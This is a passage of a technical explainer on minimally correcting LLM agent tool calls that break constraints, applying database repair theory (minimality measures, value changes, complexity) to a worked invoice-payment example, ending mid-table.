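# Choosing the minimal correction when an agent's action violates a constraint

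## What does it mean to repair an action that violates a constraint?

Repairing an action means changing it as little as possible so that the rules permit it. The problem arises in software that acts on behalf of people. A program proposes a payment, booking or file deletion that a rule forbids, and the system has to do something with the request. The word "repair" comes from database theory, which has a developed account of the similar problem of stored data that breaks the rules set for it.

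Here, an agent is a program built around a large language model that pursues a goal by operating other software. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes its work as a loop in which the model receives an instruction, plans an action, observes the result and uses it to plan the next action. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Most of the agent's actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named operation with given arguments, such as "pay" with a recipient and an amount. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent decides for itself when to call a tool, which one to call and with what arguments. An error in any of these decisions can produce an action that nobody wanted.

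A constraint is a rule that an action, or the state it leaves behind, must satisfy. Hong and colleagues give the example "refunds above $50 require approval", and note that either an attacker's manipulation or an honest mistake can cause a violation. Some constraints are per-action, meaning they apply to each action alone, like a cap on a single payment. Others are cumulative and apply to a total, like a daily spending limit, so checking them requires a record of what has already happened.

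A guard is software that checks an agent's action before it runs. Some guards use a second language model to judge the action, while others evaluate exact rules in ordinary code. Only exact rules give a guarantee. Repair in the strict sense also depends on them, because a guard that alters an action must be able to test whether the altered version complies. Many rules for agents are not exact enough for this. Of the 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% stated only broad goals, such as not fulfilling "unsafe" requests, without defining "unsafe". In three benchmarks that did state definite requirements, code could enforce 74% of them, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. A cap on a payment is a very simple constraint, but constraints of this kind are not unusual.

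### The invoice example

Suppose a principal tells an agent: "pay Acme's invoices". Three are open, A for $5,000, B for $4,000 and C for $3,000. The agent proposes a single payment of $12,000 that covers all three. Two constraints apply:

- **Constraint 1 (per-action):** no single payment may exceed $10,000.
- **Constraint 2 (cumulative):** no more than $10,000 may go to one supplier in one day.

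The proposed payment violates both constraints. It helps to consider them one at a time, because a change that satisfies the first may not satisfy the second. The example is useful because every quantity in it is known, but it is invented, so it isn't evidence of how real agents or finance departments behave.

### What a guard can do with the payment

The simplest response is to block the action. In *AgentSpec*, a small language for writing guard rules, the command "stop" ends the agent's task when a rule fires. The guard in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python functions to check a call's arguments and the database state, and blocks a failing call before it runs. Blocking prevents the violation whatever the agent intended, but it also leaves Acme unpaid.

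A guard can instead block the payment and explain why, so that the agent tries again. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about programs. They compare a bare denial, which tells the agent only that the call did not run, with one that gives the identifiers of the failed rules, the supporting evidence and a plain-language hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a related design. A language model acting as verifier intercepts the first unauthorised call that would change something, then guides the agent through the permitted workflow. The system never replays the rejected call. ToolSafe, one of the many guards surveyed in *Think Before You Act* (2026), also assesses proposed calls and returns feedback.

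These designs let the agent choose the new action. After learning that $12,000 is over the cap, it might pay $10,000, pay only invoice A, or send three payments. The explanation doesn't require the change to be small. How often agents recover well from such messages is an empirical question.

The agent could also ask the principal. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but there may be other people called Bob, so the rule makes the agent pause for confirmation whenever the recipient is not a verified family member. A yes or no settles that case, because the rule exists to obtain the user's consent. But if the cap in the invoice case came from the principal's bank, the $12,000 payment would still be forbidden even if the principal approved it. It would then be more useful to ask which permitted payment to make instead.

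The remaining response is to correct the action. A correction is any change that turns a violating action into a permitted one. *AgentSpec* allows a crude form of it, in which the rule's author names a substitute in advance. One of its driving rules fires when another vehicle is closer than 10 metres and then sets the following distance to 10 and the overtaking distance to 20, whatever the driving software had planned. *LEANGUARD* contains something more flexible, a search that starts from the call the agent proposed. Write x for the proposed arguments and C for a finite set of candidate replacements. The search looks for a candidate x′ such that

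x′ ∈ C, EditOK(x, x′) holds, and the policy allows the call with x′.

EditOK is a test, written in advance, for whether an edit preserves the user's intent. In the paper's example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and an agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search can cut the 70 to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues tested the search on recorded denials, but the running guard does not yet call it.

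They call the result a repair. Database theory uses the term more strictly, for a correction that is also minimal by some stated measure of change. The condition above does not require minimality. A cut from 70 to 10 would also meet the budget, and whether the search returned 40 or 10 would depend on the candidates supplied, their order and how EditOK was written.

Corrections of a payment come in three basic forms. Deletion drops the action or some of its parts. Value change keeps the action but alters one or more of its arguments. Splitting replaces the action with several smaller ones that together do all or part of its work. Here is one of each for the invoice example, with only constraint 1 in force:

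| Correction | What the agent sends | What happens to the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | One payment of $9,000, with invoice C dropped | A and B are paid, C stays open |
| Value change | One payment of $10,000 | $2,000 of the $12,000 stays owing |
| Splitting | One payment of $9,000 for A and B, another of $3,000 for C | All three are paid |

### Repair in database theory

In the theory, a database is a finite set of facts. An integrity constraint is a condition that the facts should satisfy if the database is to be an appropriate model of external reality, as Bertossi puts it in *Database Repairing and Consistent Query Answering*. A database that satisfies all its constraints is consistent.

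A database system traditionally rejects an update that would violate a constraint, much as a guard blocks an agent's action, or compensates for it with further updates. Chomicki and Marcinkowski (2005), in *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions*, explain why this is often impractical. If merging data from independent sources gives one person two addresses, no single update caused the violation. The updates have also usually taken effect already, so the system can no longer reject them.

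Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, proposed a way of working with such data as they stand, and most later work on the subject builds on that paper. Its central notion is the repair: a database that satisfies the constraints and differs minimally from the one at hand. Wijsen, in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, illustrates it with a table of suppliers in which each supplier number should occur once:

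| Supplier | Name | Status | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Smith | 20 | London |
| S2 | Jones | 10 | Paris |
| S2 | Jones | 15 | Paris |

Supplier S2 appears twice, with status 10 in one row and status 15 in the other. Deleting either row restores consistency, so there are two repairs. (Wijsen also considers giving one of the rows a new supplier number, which produces many more.) Nothing in the table favours one repair over another, but some facts hold in all of them, such as that S2 is a supplier with a lower status than S1. Database theorists call what holds in every repair the consistent answer. It doesn't include S2 having status 10, because S2 has status 15 in the other repair.

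In Wijsen's general definition, a repair is a consistent database such that no other consistent database takes strictly less effort to reach from the original. Wijsen deliberately leaves open how to compare effort, and different ways of measuring it give different repairs.

### The payment as a set of facts

The application to agents is a fairly direct analogy, not a result of database theory. The proposed action corresponds to a set of facts, the constraint on the agent to an integrity constraint, and a minimally corrected action to a repair.

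The repair depends heavily on how the action is written down. Suppose first that the whole payment is a single fact, "pay Acme $12,000." Constraint 1 then limits individual records, like the rule in Chomicki and Marcinkowski that no employee may earn more than $200,000. They observe that when deletion is the only remedy, such a rule always has exactly one repair, which keeps every record that complies and deletes the rest. In the invoice example, that repair is the empty set, so deleting the payment has the same effect as blocking it.

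The payment can also be written as three facts, one for each invoice it covers, with the amount as their sum. The cap then applies to the three together. Dropping any one invoice meets it, since the remaining two total $7,000, $8,000 or $9,000. This gives three repairs by deletion instead of one, although neither the money nor the rule has changed. A guard that receives only a recipient and an amount cannot find these repairs.

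Value change and splitting also have counterparts in database repair. Changing an amount is equivalent to removing one fact and adding another, while splitting removes one and adds several. A cumulative constraint also involves facts outside the proposed action, namely the payments already made that day. A database repair may alter any record involved in a conflict, but a guard can alter only what has not yet happened. If $6,000 went to Acme in the morning, the guard can't change that payment, so it has to make the whole correction to the action proposed for the afternoon.

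### Agents that repair their own state

Researchers studied integrity constraints for agents well before language models could call tools. In *Error-Tolerant Agents*, Eiter, Mascardi and Subrahmanian considered programs that are built on existing databases and other software and follow written rules. Such an agent shares its data with other programs and people, and any of them may change the data in a way that breaks the agent's constraints. Eiter and colleagues call an agent "corrupted" when this happens, or when it can find no valid set of actions to take. They wanted a corrupted agent to recover, and meanwhile to keep serving every request the damage did not affect. For example, an agent that manages 30 tables, one of them corrupted, should still answer questions about the other 29.

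The agent recovers by using a library of repair actions. It can reset to its initial state, roll back to the last state known to be consistent, or add and delete particular facts until the broken constraint holds again. Eiter and colleagues cite the 1999 work on database repair, but their agent looks for the most valuable consistent state it can reach, not the smallest change. Its developer supplies a function that gives each state a value, and there is no penalty for the repair actions. In their example, three robots move on a grid where no two may share a square, and the value increases with the distance between them. The best repair sends the robots to three corners of the grid, although a step or two would have satisfied the constraint.

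Another difference is that Eiter and colleagues repair the state an agent is in after something has gone wrong, whereas a guard that corrects the $12,000 payment repairs a proposed action while the state is still sound.

### Where the analogy strains

Database theorists turned to repair largely because rejection came too late or had no clear target. That reason doesn't apply to a guard, which checks an action before it runs and can always block it. The reason to correct the action instead is that the principal asked for a result, and blocking does not deliver it.

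Database repair also differs from action repair because a database records what is true, while an action expresses what someone wants. Bienvenu (2024) explains in *Repair-Based Semantics for Querying Inconsistent Data* that the set of possible repairs serves as a substitute when one cannot identify the true consistent database. Supplier S2 has some actual status, and at least one of the two rows is wrong about it. But the principal does owe Acme $12,000, and the instruction to pay it contains no mistake. The cap limits what may be done about the debt, so investigation would not uncover a "true" payment of $10,000 or $9,000 behind the proposal. The missing information is a preference that the principal may never have formed: which invoice could wait, or whether Acme would mind a part payment.

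The analogy holds better when the agent has made an error. If it had misread the invoices and proposed $21,000, there would be a correct figure to recover, and the violation would be a sign that something was wrong with the proposal. A guard that is given only an amount over the cap cannot distinguish this case from one where the agent made no error, and the nearest permitted amount is $10,000 in both.

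Database theory can also leave the choice between repairs open, but a guard cannot, because it has to send one particular payment or none. Bertossi calls the repair an auxiliary notion, used to define which answers are safe to give, and the inconsistent database may stay as it is. A query about S2's status can go without a definite answer for years.

The payment may be impossible to take back once it is sent. Eiter and colleagues recommend rollback only where actions are reversible, since an agent that has sent a fax, for example, probably can't recall it. Hong and colleagues count an irreversible transaction among the single incidents that can do severe damage. For a guard, paying too little is therefore easier to correct than making a payment it should have withheld. If it pays Acme $9,000 when the principal would have preferred $10,000, a later payment can make up the difference, with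 some delay and perhaps a late fee. If it pays an invoice that the principal meant to dispute, the principal may be unable to recover the money.

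## What makes one correction smaller than another?

Wijsen's definition of a repair leaves open how to compare effort, and a guard can't look for the smallest correction until someone settles that. Most proposals in database theory start from the facts on which two databases differ. Write D for the original set of facts and D′ for a corrected one. Their symmetric difference is

Δ(D, D′) = (D \ D′) ∪ (D′ \ D),

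which contains every fact the correction removes and every fact it adds.

### Measures of change

Lopatenko and Bertossi (2016), in *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases under Cardinality-Based and Incremental Repair*, set out the main ways of comparing these differences. The oldest compares them as sets. A permitted D′ is set-minimal if there is no permitted D″ with

Δ(D, D″) ⊊ Δ(D, D′),

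that is, if no permitted alternative makes only some of the same changes. One can also count. D′ is cardinality-minimal if there is no permitted D″ with

|Δ(D, D″)| < |Δ(D, D′)|.

Every cardinality-minimal repair is also set-minimal, since making only some of its changes means making fewer, but a set-minimal repair may not be cardinality-minimal. Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi, in *Consistent query answers on numerical databases under aggregate constraints*, give the example of a firm's cash budget that a scanner has misread. The total for receipts reads 250, but the items add up to 220. Changing the total to 220 makes every sum in the budget correct, and so does keeping the total and changing three other figures. Neither set of changed figures contains the other, so both corrections are set-minimal, but only the single change is cardinality-minimal.

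A weighted cost gives each fact f a positive weight w(f) and adds up the weights of the changes:

cost(D, D′) = Σ w(f), summed over the facts f in Δ(D, D′).

If every weight is 1, the total weight equals the count. Livshits, Kimelfeld and Roy (2017), in *Computing Optimal Repairs for Functional Dependencies*, use weights to express how much one trusts each row. Weights can create ties as well as break them. In their example, one row with weight 2 lists a company's headquarters as Paris, and two rows with weight 1 each list it as Madrid. Deleting the Paris row removes fewer rows than deleting the two Madrid rows, but both corrections have a total weight of 2.

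Flesca and colleagues also say that counting changes is reasonable when a scanner caused the errors, because the correction with the fewest changes assumes the fewest misreadings, which is probably what happened. When the data came from several sources and nobody knows which is out of date, they recommend set-minimality, because the number of rows on each side doesn't indicate which side is current.

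### Deleting invoices to meet the daily limit

Take the three Acme invoices as separate facts again, this time under constraint 2, the daily limit of $10,000, and suppose Acme has received nothing yet today. As with the cap, dropping any one of A ($5,000), B ($4,000) and C ($3,000) is enough:

| Invoices kept | Amount paid | Invoices dropped | Amount dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $9,000 | 1 | $3,000 |
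| A and C | $8,000 | 1 | $4,000 |
| B and C | $7,000 | 1 | $5,000 |

All three corrections are set-minimal, because putting the missing invoice back brings the total to $12,000 again. All three are also cardinality-minimal, because each drops only one invoice. If the invoices are weighted by amount, the smallest correction is to drop C and keep A and B. But that weighting assumes the principal wants to pay as much as possible today. If C is the overdue invoice, it is the wrong one to drop.

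Now suppose A is for $9,000 instead. It no longer fits within the limit with either B or C, but B and C still fit together. The set-minimal repairs are {A} and {B, C}. {B, C} is the smaller correction by number of invoices, because it drops one instead of two, but {A} is smaller by money, because it pays $9,000 instead of $7,000.

Under a single spending limit, minimising the number of dropped invoices consistently works against large bills. A guard keeps the most invoices by starting with the smallest and continuing until the next one doesn't fit, so it would keep postponing the largest. The argument from scanning errors doesn't justify this, since invoice A is no more likely to be a mistake than B and C. The count also depends on how Acme bills. If B and C had arrived as one invoice for $7,000, the repairs would tie at one dropped invoice each.

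Ties are common in databases too. *Topology-Aware Subset Repair via Entropy-Guided Density and Graph Decomposition* (Zhao, Han and Wan, 2026) includes a table of ten employees in which every row conflicts with at least one other. The paper lists three sets of six rows whose removal restores consistency, but only one of them leaves the four rows labelled clean. Zhao and colleagues use weights to choose between such sets, but they warn that the result depends heavily on how the weights are defined. For invoices, the weights would have to come from the principal's priorities, which a later section discusses.

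### Why deletion always looks smallest

So far the only operation has been deletion. The picture changes for the worse when value changes and splits compete with it under the same measure. Take the payment as a single fact, pay(Acme, 12,000), with only constraint 1 in force, the cap of $10,000 on each payment. If one records a value change as removing the old fact and inserting a new one, the three basic corrections look like this:

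| Correction | Removed | Added | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | pay(Acme, 12,000) | nothing | 1 |
| Value change | pay(Acme, 12,000) | pay(Acme, 10,000) | 2 |
| Splitting | pay(Acme, 12,000) | pay(Acme, 9,000) and pay(Acme, 3,000) | 3 |

The value change and the split each include the one change that deletion makes, plus at least one more. So neither is set-minimal or cardinality-minimal, and deletion has a lower total weight than either under any choice of positive weights.

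More generally, suppose a correction replaces a fact f with new facts g₁, …, gₖ. Its set of changes, {f, g₁, …, gₖ}, properly contains {f}, so deleting f alone is a smaller correction whenever it satisfies the constraints.

Denial constraints, a large class, forbid certain combinations of facts. Removing a fact can't create a forbidden combination, so if the constraints permit a set of facts that includes the replacement, they also permit the set without it. Chomicki and Marcinkowski observe that only deletions can remove violations of denial constraints, so allowing insertions as well gives no new repairs. A payment cap is a denial constraint, and a daily limit behaves like one as long as every amount is positive.

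The main difficulty in applying the theory to agents is that its standard measure can rank corrections in the reverse of the order the principal would prefer. By that measure, the smallest correction is to pay Acme nothing. Paying $10,000 is twice as large a change, and paying the whole debt in two permitted parts is three times as large. If the principal just wants the invoices paid, and the cap allows separate payments, then paying in two parts is the best correction and paying nothing is the worst.

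In database theory, Lopatenko and Bertossi, as well as Flesca and colleagues, note that a value change may not be minimal if one simulates it by a deletion and an insertion. Work on value changes therefore usually treats them as a separate operation with its own measure.

Zhao and colleagues, however, prefer deletion because new values often lack justification and may introduce new errors. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (2019) gives another reason: deleting a fact resolves every conflict it is part of, whereas changing one of its values may not. If a payment is over the cap and also goes to an unapproved supplier, lowering the amount fixes only the first problem. A guard that only deletes will also never send a payment that the agent did not propose. These are good reasons to treat deletion as the safe option, but they don't show that it loses the least of what the principal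 asked for.

Adding a constraint that Acme must receive some payment today would rule out deleting the only payment, so a replacement could be minimal. But pay(Acme, 10,000) and pay(Acme, 1) would be equally good replacements, because each makes two changes and neither set of changes contains the other. Distinguishing them requires a measure that accounts for the distance between numbers, which the next section covers.

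### Which operations, and which units?

Grimaldi and Pin Baque, in *Model Repairing And Belief Change Operators*, give a general form that makes the source of the difficulty clearer. Adapted to the notation used here, it is

repairs of D = the minimal elements, under ≤, of (permitted outcomes ∩ admissible outcomes).

The constraints determine only which outcomes are permitted. Finding the smallest correction also requires choosing a set of admissible outcomes, such as only those reachable by deletion, and an ordering ≤ that compares their distance from D. Either choice can change which correction is smallest.

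*Distance Semantics for Database Repair*, by Arieli, Denecker and Bruynooghe, shows that the smallest correction can depend on the unit of change. In its example, Alice is a director and Bob is not, both earn 1,000, and a constraint requires a director to earn more than any other employee. When the distance counts whole facts, each removed or added fact adds 1/2. Deleting the fact that Alice is a director therefore adds 1/2, while changing a salary adds 1 because it removes one fact and adds another. Deletion is the smaller correction, although a typing error in one of the salaries seems a more likely explanation. The paper then considers a distance that also measures changes within a fact. If a fact has m arguments, changing one of them adds 1/(2m), while deleting the fact still adds 1/2. A salary fact has two arguments, a name and an amount, so changing the amount now adds 1/4 and is a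 smaller correction than deletion.

Reducing pay(Acme, 12,000) to pay(Acme, 10,000) has a distance of 1/4 by the same measure, and deleting the payment has a distance of 1/2. The distance for splitting it depends on whether the old payment may correspond to more than one new payment. If it may correspond to only one, the other counts as an addition, and the total is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Arieli and colleagues also allow one old fact to correspond to several new ones, which they call linking. The split then has a distance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the same as deletion.

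In general, a linked split into k payments that differ from the original only in the amount has size k/(2m), so it is smaller than deletion when k is less than m. If the payment tool also took a currency and a reference, m would be 4 and the two-way split would have size 1/4. Splitting would then be clearly smaller than deletion, although the same money would go to the same supplier. Measures of this kind depend on how the programmer happened to design the tool, so someone applying them to agents would need to set the weight of each argument deliberately.

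Which operations are allowed matters at least as much. Arieli and colleagues begin with a database that contains p and r, and a rule that p requires q. The two smallest corrections are to delete p and to insert q. If p is a payment and q is the record of its approval, forging the approval is as small a change as cancelling the payment.

Value changes raise the same problem. Suppose that each invoice payment in the example has a supplier, a date and an amount. Constraint 2 limits what one supplier can receive in one day, so the guard could satisfy it by changing any one of these three arguments for invoice C. It could lower the amount to $1,000, move the payment to tomorrow, or send the $3,000 to a different company. Similarly, one correction to Livshits and colleagues' table of offices moves the Paris office to a facility, "F01", that appears nowhere in the original table. By their weights,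 this correction has a total of 2, while the two they show that settle on a single city for the headquarters have totals of 3 and 4.

One remedy is to limit which values may change. Flesca and colleagues allow changes only to designated numerical attributes, such as prices and weights. Bertossi (2017), in *Specifying and Computing Causes for Query Answers in Databases via Database Repairs*, considers replacing a value with a null, which avoids inventing a new one. A payment with a blank amount cannot run, but the guard could tell from the blank what to ask the principal. The EditOK test in *LEANGUARD* similarly excludes edits that don't preserve the user's intent. In all these cases, a person has to decide what may change before any measure of size can produce a sensible result.

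### How hard it is to find a smallest repair

Finding a smallest repair can be computationally hard even when the operations and the measure are fixed. The most detailed results concern functional dependencies. A functional dependency X → Y requires any two rows with the same values for the attributes X to have the same values for Y. In the supplier table from the previous section, for example, the supplier number determines the name, status and city.

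For some sets of dependencies, an algorithm can find a smallest repair in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rows. For others the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The division differs between deletions and value changes (the double arrow means that each attribute determines the other):

| Dependencies | Fewest deletions | Fewest value changes |
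|---|---|---|
| supplier number → name, status, city | Easy | Easy |
| product → price; buyer → email | Hard | Easy |
| buyer ↔ email; buyer → address | Easy | Hard |
| email → buyer; buyer → address | Hard | Hard |

Livshits and colleagues determined, for every set of functional dependencies, whether a smallest repair by deletion can be found in polynomial time. Their algorithm repeatedly simplifies the problem. If all the dependencies share an attribute on the left, for example, it divides the table by the value of that attribute and solves each part separately. If the simplifications eliminate every dependency, the algorithm finds a smallest repair in polynomial time, even when the rows have different weights. Otherwise, the problem is NP-hard, and so is getting arbitrarily close to the minimum. A polynomial-time method can still guarantee a repair in which the total weight of the deleted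 rows is at most twice the minimum.

Value changes were harder to classify. Livshits and colleagues claimed a hardness proof for the third row of the table, but later found an error in it. In August 2026, Kimelfeld and Livshits proved in *Optimal Repairs for Unary Functional Dependencies* that the case is indeed hard. They also found a flaw in another group's proof for two attributes that each determine a third. That proof put the minimum cost of repairing a certain table at 2m or more, where m is the number of clauses in a logical formula, but filling one column with a single value repairs the table at a cost of at most 3m/2. Kimelfeld and Livshits gave a new proof for this case.

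Their main theorem covers all unary dependencies, which are those with a single attribute on the left. The dependencies can be split into groups that have no attributes in common. Finding the fewest value changes is easy if, in every group, either all the dependencies have the same attribute on the left or the group consists of two attributes that determine each other. Otherwise it is NP-hard. The same cases are easy and the same cases are NP-hard when changes to some cells count more than changes to others. There is still no complete classification for dependencies with several attributes on the left.

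Results on sums are closer to the invoice example than results on functional dependencies, because a spending limit bounds a sum. Flesca and colleagues studied constraints that bound sums of values in a database, with value changes as the only operation. Deciding whether any repair exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether a given repair is minimal is comparably hard (coNP-complete). These results cover cases with many interacting constraints, and a single daily limit is much easier. Paying nothing always satisfies it, and dropping the largest invoices first gives the fewest deletions. Choosing invoices to maximize the total paid within the limit is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, but standard methods solve it quickly when the limit is a modest whole number.

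### A single action and a long plan

The hardness results describe how the work grows as a table gets larger, and a single tool call is tiny by comparison. A payment covering n invoices has 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is 8 for three invoices and about a million for twenty. A call with four arguments and ten candidate values for each has 10,000 combinations. An amount in cents can take far more values, but under a simple cap the guard usually needs only the largest permitted one. In these cases, a computer can test every candidate by brute force and return all the smallest corrections, not just one.

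A long record of past payments does not change this much. Lopatenko and Bertossi consider a consistent database of n facts that receives m new ones, which resembles an agent proposing m actions when everything so far has been in order. Under functional dependencies, they can find the smallest number of deletions in time proportional to

log m × (1.2852ᵐ + m·n).

The number of old facts is only a multiplier, but the number of new facts appears in an exponent. The exponential term is about 12 for 10 new facts and about 79 billion for 100. The method allows a repair to delete old facts, but a guard can't undo past payments, so it has even fewer options to consider.

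A long plan can have too many possible corrections to list. Forty proposed actions have about a trillion subsets, before the guard considers any value changes or splits. The number of repairs can also be too large to list. Chomicki and Marcinkowski describe a table of 2n rows that has 2ⁿ repairs. Similarly, a travel plan with 30 pairs of clashing bookings, where one booking in each pair must be dropped, has more than a billion repairs.

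In the travel plan, the guard can treat each pair separately, which leaves 30 small choices. Zhao and colleagues use the same idea when they divide a large set of conflicts into independent groups. But a cumulative constraint can prevent this. If one budget covers all the bookings, the choice for one pair affects how much money is left for the others.

A guard can avoid the search by checking actions one at a time as the agent proposes them and blocking any that would break a constraint. With a daily limit, this produces a set-minimal result, because adding any blocked payment at the end of the day would still exceed the limit. However, which set-minimal result it produces depends on the order of the proposals. With invoice A at $9,000, an agent that starts with A will pay only A, while one that starts with B or C will pay both B and C but not A. Unless someone has told the agent which invoices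 matter most, that order may just be the order in which it read them.

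## When is it better to change a value than to delete the action?

Deleting an action also removes any parts of it that were right. Counting removed and added facts ignores this loss, which makes deletion look like the smallest correction. Wijsen made this point about databases in *Database Repairing Using Updates* in 2005, when nearly all work on repair still deleted and inserted whole rows. Deleting a row to remove a wrong value also loses its correct values, and the loss is greatest in tables where most columns are reliable and only one or two tend to contain errors. Wijsen proposed changing the wrong value and keeping the rest of the row.

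Like such rows, many tool calls are mostly correct. The proposed payment to Acme has the right recipient, date and invoices, and only its amount breaks a rule.

### Wijsen's table of cars

Wijsen's example is a small table called CARS:

| Model | Version | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| sedan | luxury | upper |
| sedan | standard | lower |

The possible price ranges are bottom, lower, medium and upper. Four constraints apply:

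- **Medium-price rule:** every model in the upper range also has a standard version in the medium range.
- **Luxury rule:** only luxury versions are in the upper range.
- **One-price rule:** a model and version together have one price range.
- **Bottom-price rule:** a model with a luxury version has no version in the bottom range.

The table breaks the medium-price rule because it has an upper-range sedan but no standard sedan in the medium range. Adding the missing row would give the standard sedan two price ranges and break the one-price rule. Someone who can only delete and insert rows can either delete the luxury row, or delete the standard row and insert (sedan, standard, medium). Deleting the luxury row leaves no luxury cars in the table, although at most one value in that row was wrong.

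Wijsen instead replaces a suspect value with a variable, which stands for an unknown value. The result is a "fix" if some value for the variable can satisfy all the constraints, if necessary with extra rows, and if the fix keeps as many of the original values as possible. CARS has five fixes:

| Suspect value | Fix | What x can be |
|---|---|---|
| Model, first row | (x, luxury, upper), (sedan, standard, lower) | Any model except sedan |
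| Price range, first row | (sedan, luxury, x), (sedan, standard, lower) | Lower or medium |
| Model, second row | (sedan, luxury, upper), (x, standard, lower) | Any model except sedan |
| Version, second row | (sedan, luxury, upper), (sedan, x, lower) | Any version except standard and luxury |
| Price range, second row | (sedan, luxury, upper), (sedan, standard, x) | Medium |

The remaining value, the version in the first row, doesn't give a fix. The luxury rule would force the variable to be "luxury" again.

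Filling in the variable turns a fix into a repair. Suppose the model in the first row should have been a coupe. The medium-price rule then applies to the coupe, so the repair also adds the row (coupe, standard, medium). Any other new model name would also work, so this fix alone has infinitely many repairs. If the fix instead replaces the price range in the second row with a variable x, there is only one repair. The medium-price rule adds (sedan, standard, medium), and the one-price rule then requires x to be "medium". The only net change is from "lower" to "medium".

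All the repairs contain a luxury version and a standard version, so those facts survive whichever value was wrong. (Wijsen also shows how to summarise all the repairs in a single table, the nucleus, which matters later for what to show the user.)

A fix for an action specifies which argument must change, but not its new value. For example, the single payment pay(Acme, 12,000, today) violates constraint 2, which limits payments to one supplier to $10,000 a day. Its only one-argument fix is pay(Acme, x, today), where x is at most 10,000. Changing the recipient or the date wouldn't help, because $12,000 is over the limit for any supplier on any day. If the agent instead proposes a separate payment for each invoice, there are nine such fixes, one for each supplier, date and amount in those payments.

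Wijsen also doesn't allow the same variable to appear twice in a fix. Suppose a table gives Ed two conflicting salaries, one of which happens to equal An's. A shared variable would change An's salary along with Ed's, although nothing suggests that An's is wrong. Similarly, if a guard lowers one of two equal payments, their being equal is no reason to lower the other.

### Measuring how far a value moves

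Once a guard knows that the amount must change, it still has to choose a number. Flesca and colleagues define repair for constraints on sums, which have the form

c₁·S₁ + … + cₙ·Sₙ ≤ K.

Each S is the sum of a numerical column over the rows that meet some condition, and K and each c are constants. Constraint 2 is a simple case, with one sum for each supplier and day, and with K = 10,000. An update names a row, a column and a new value. A repair is a set of updates, at most one per cell, that makes all the sums comply. Flesca and colleagues reject row deletion for scanned documents because it would imply that the scanner had added a row that was not in the original.

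However, their two notions of minimality depend only on which cells change, so lowering invoice C from $3,000 to $1,000 counts the same as lowering it to $1. Kimelfeld and Livshits minimise the number of changed cells, which also ignores the size of each change.

Bertossi, Bravo and colleagues, in *Complexity and Approximation of Fixing Numerical Attributes in Databases Under Integrity Constraints*, an early paper on repairing numbers, measure how far each value moves. They call the attributes that may change "fixable" and all others "rigid", and they minimise the square distance

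Δ(D, D′) = Σ α_A · (t[A] − t′[A])²,

summed over every row t and fixable attribute A. Here t′ is the corrected row, and α_A is a weight that says how much a change to A matters.

The weights can determine which attribute changes. In another version of the paper, *Fixing Numerical Attributes Under Integrity Constraints*, a company pays at most 6,000 to anyone with less than five years' experience, but Robert has four years and earns 8,000. The size of a correction is the square of the change multiplied by the attribute's weight. With a weight of 1 for experience and one millionth for salary, adding a year of experience has a size of 1 and cutting the salary by 2,000 has a size of 4, so the smallest correction is to add the year. If the salary weight were ten times smaller, the salary cut would have a size of 0.4 and be the smallest correction instead.

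In their next example, two corrections are equally small. A shop doesn't let customers under 18 spend more than 25 on one item or more than 50 in total, and its records show a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old over these limits. One correction reduces four amounts, at a distance of 2² + 2² + 1² + 1² = 10. The other changes the 15-year-old's age to 18 and reduces the 16-year-old's total, at a distance of 3² + 1² = 10. In a database, the age may well be a typing error. But if an agent were making the purchase, a guard that changed the buyer's age would falsify a fact to get round the rule. A guard should therefore treat facts about the world as rigid when a rule tests them.

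Kaminsky, Kimelfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Databases over Metric Spaces with Coincidence Constraints*, generalise the idea to any values with a sensible distance between them. A metric space is a set of points with a distance δ that is zero only between a point and itself, is the same in both directions, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. The cost of a repair E of a database D is

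cost(D, E) = Σ w(c) · δ(D(c), E(c)),

summed over all cells c, where w(c) is the weight of the cell's column. If δ is 1 between any two different values, the cost is the weighted number of changed cells. If the values are numbers and δ is |x − y|, it is the weighted total of the changes. (Their constraints concern which cells may share a value, not sums, but the cost applies to both.)

One example matches handwritten vaccination records to a trusted list of patient numbers, which an infinite weight protects from changes. The best repair depends on whether the distance counts changed numbers or changed digits. The repair that changes the fewest numbers alters four of them but seven digits in total, while the repair that changes the fewest digits alters five numbers by one digit each.

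Kaminsky and colleagues also consider limiting how much any one value may change. Such a limit can rule out every repair. If the principal allowed a cut of at most $500 per invoice, the three cuts could save only $1,500 of the $2,000 needed.

*Efficient Query Repair for Aggregate Constraints* (2025) is closer to the agent's case because it corrects a request rather than stored data. When a user's database query returns a result that breaks a constraint on a total or a count, the method adjusts the numbers in the query's conditions. It measures each adjustment relative to the original number, as |c′ − c| / |c|, so a change from 10 to 20 counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

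### Cutting the invoices to fit the daily limit

Under constraint 2, the guard has to cut $2,000 from invoices A ($5,000), B ($4,000) and C ($3,000). We assume it can change only the amounts, and we call the three cuts a, b and c.

The nearest permitted point in Euclidean distance minimises a² + b² + c² subject to a + b + c ≥ 2,000. Squaring penalises one large cut more than several small ones with the same total, so the solution cuts each payment by $666.67 and settles none of the invoices in full.

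The smallest possible total cut, a + b + c, is $2,000, but it can be divided among the invoices in infinitely many ways, or about 20 billion in whole cents. Also requiring the fewest changed amounts leaves three options, each of which takes the full $2,000 from one invoice. Minimising the relative change then selects A, because $2,000 is 40% of A, compared with 50% of B and 67% of C.

| Correction | Paid on A | Paid on B | Paid on C | Total paid | Settled in full |
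|---|---|---|---|---|---|
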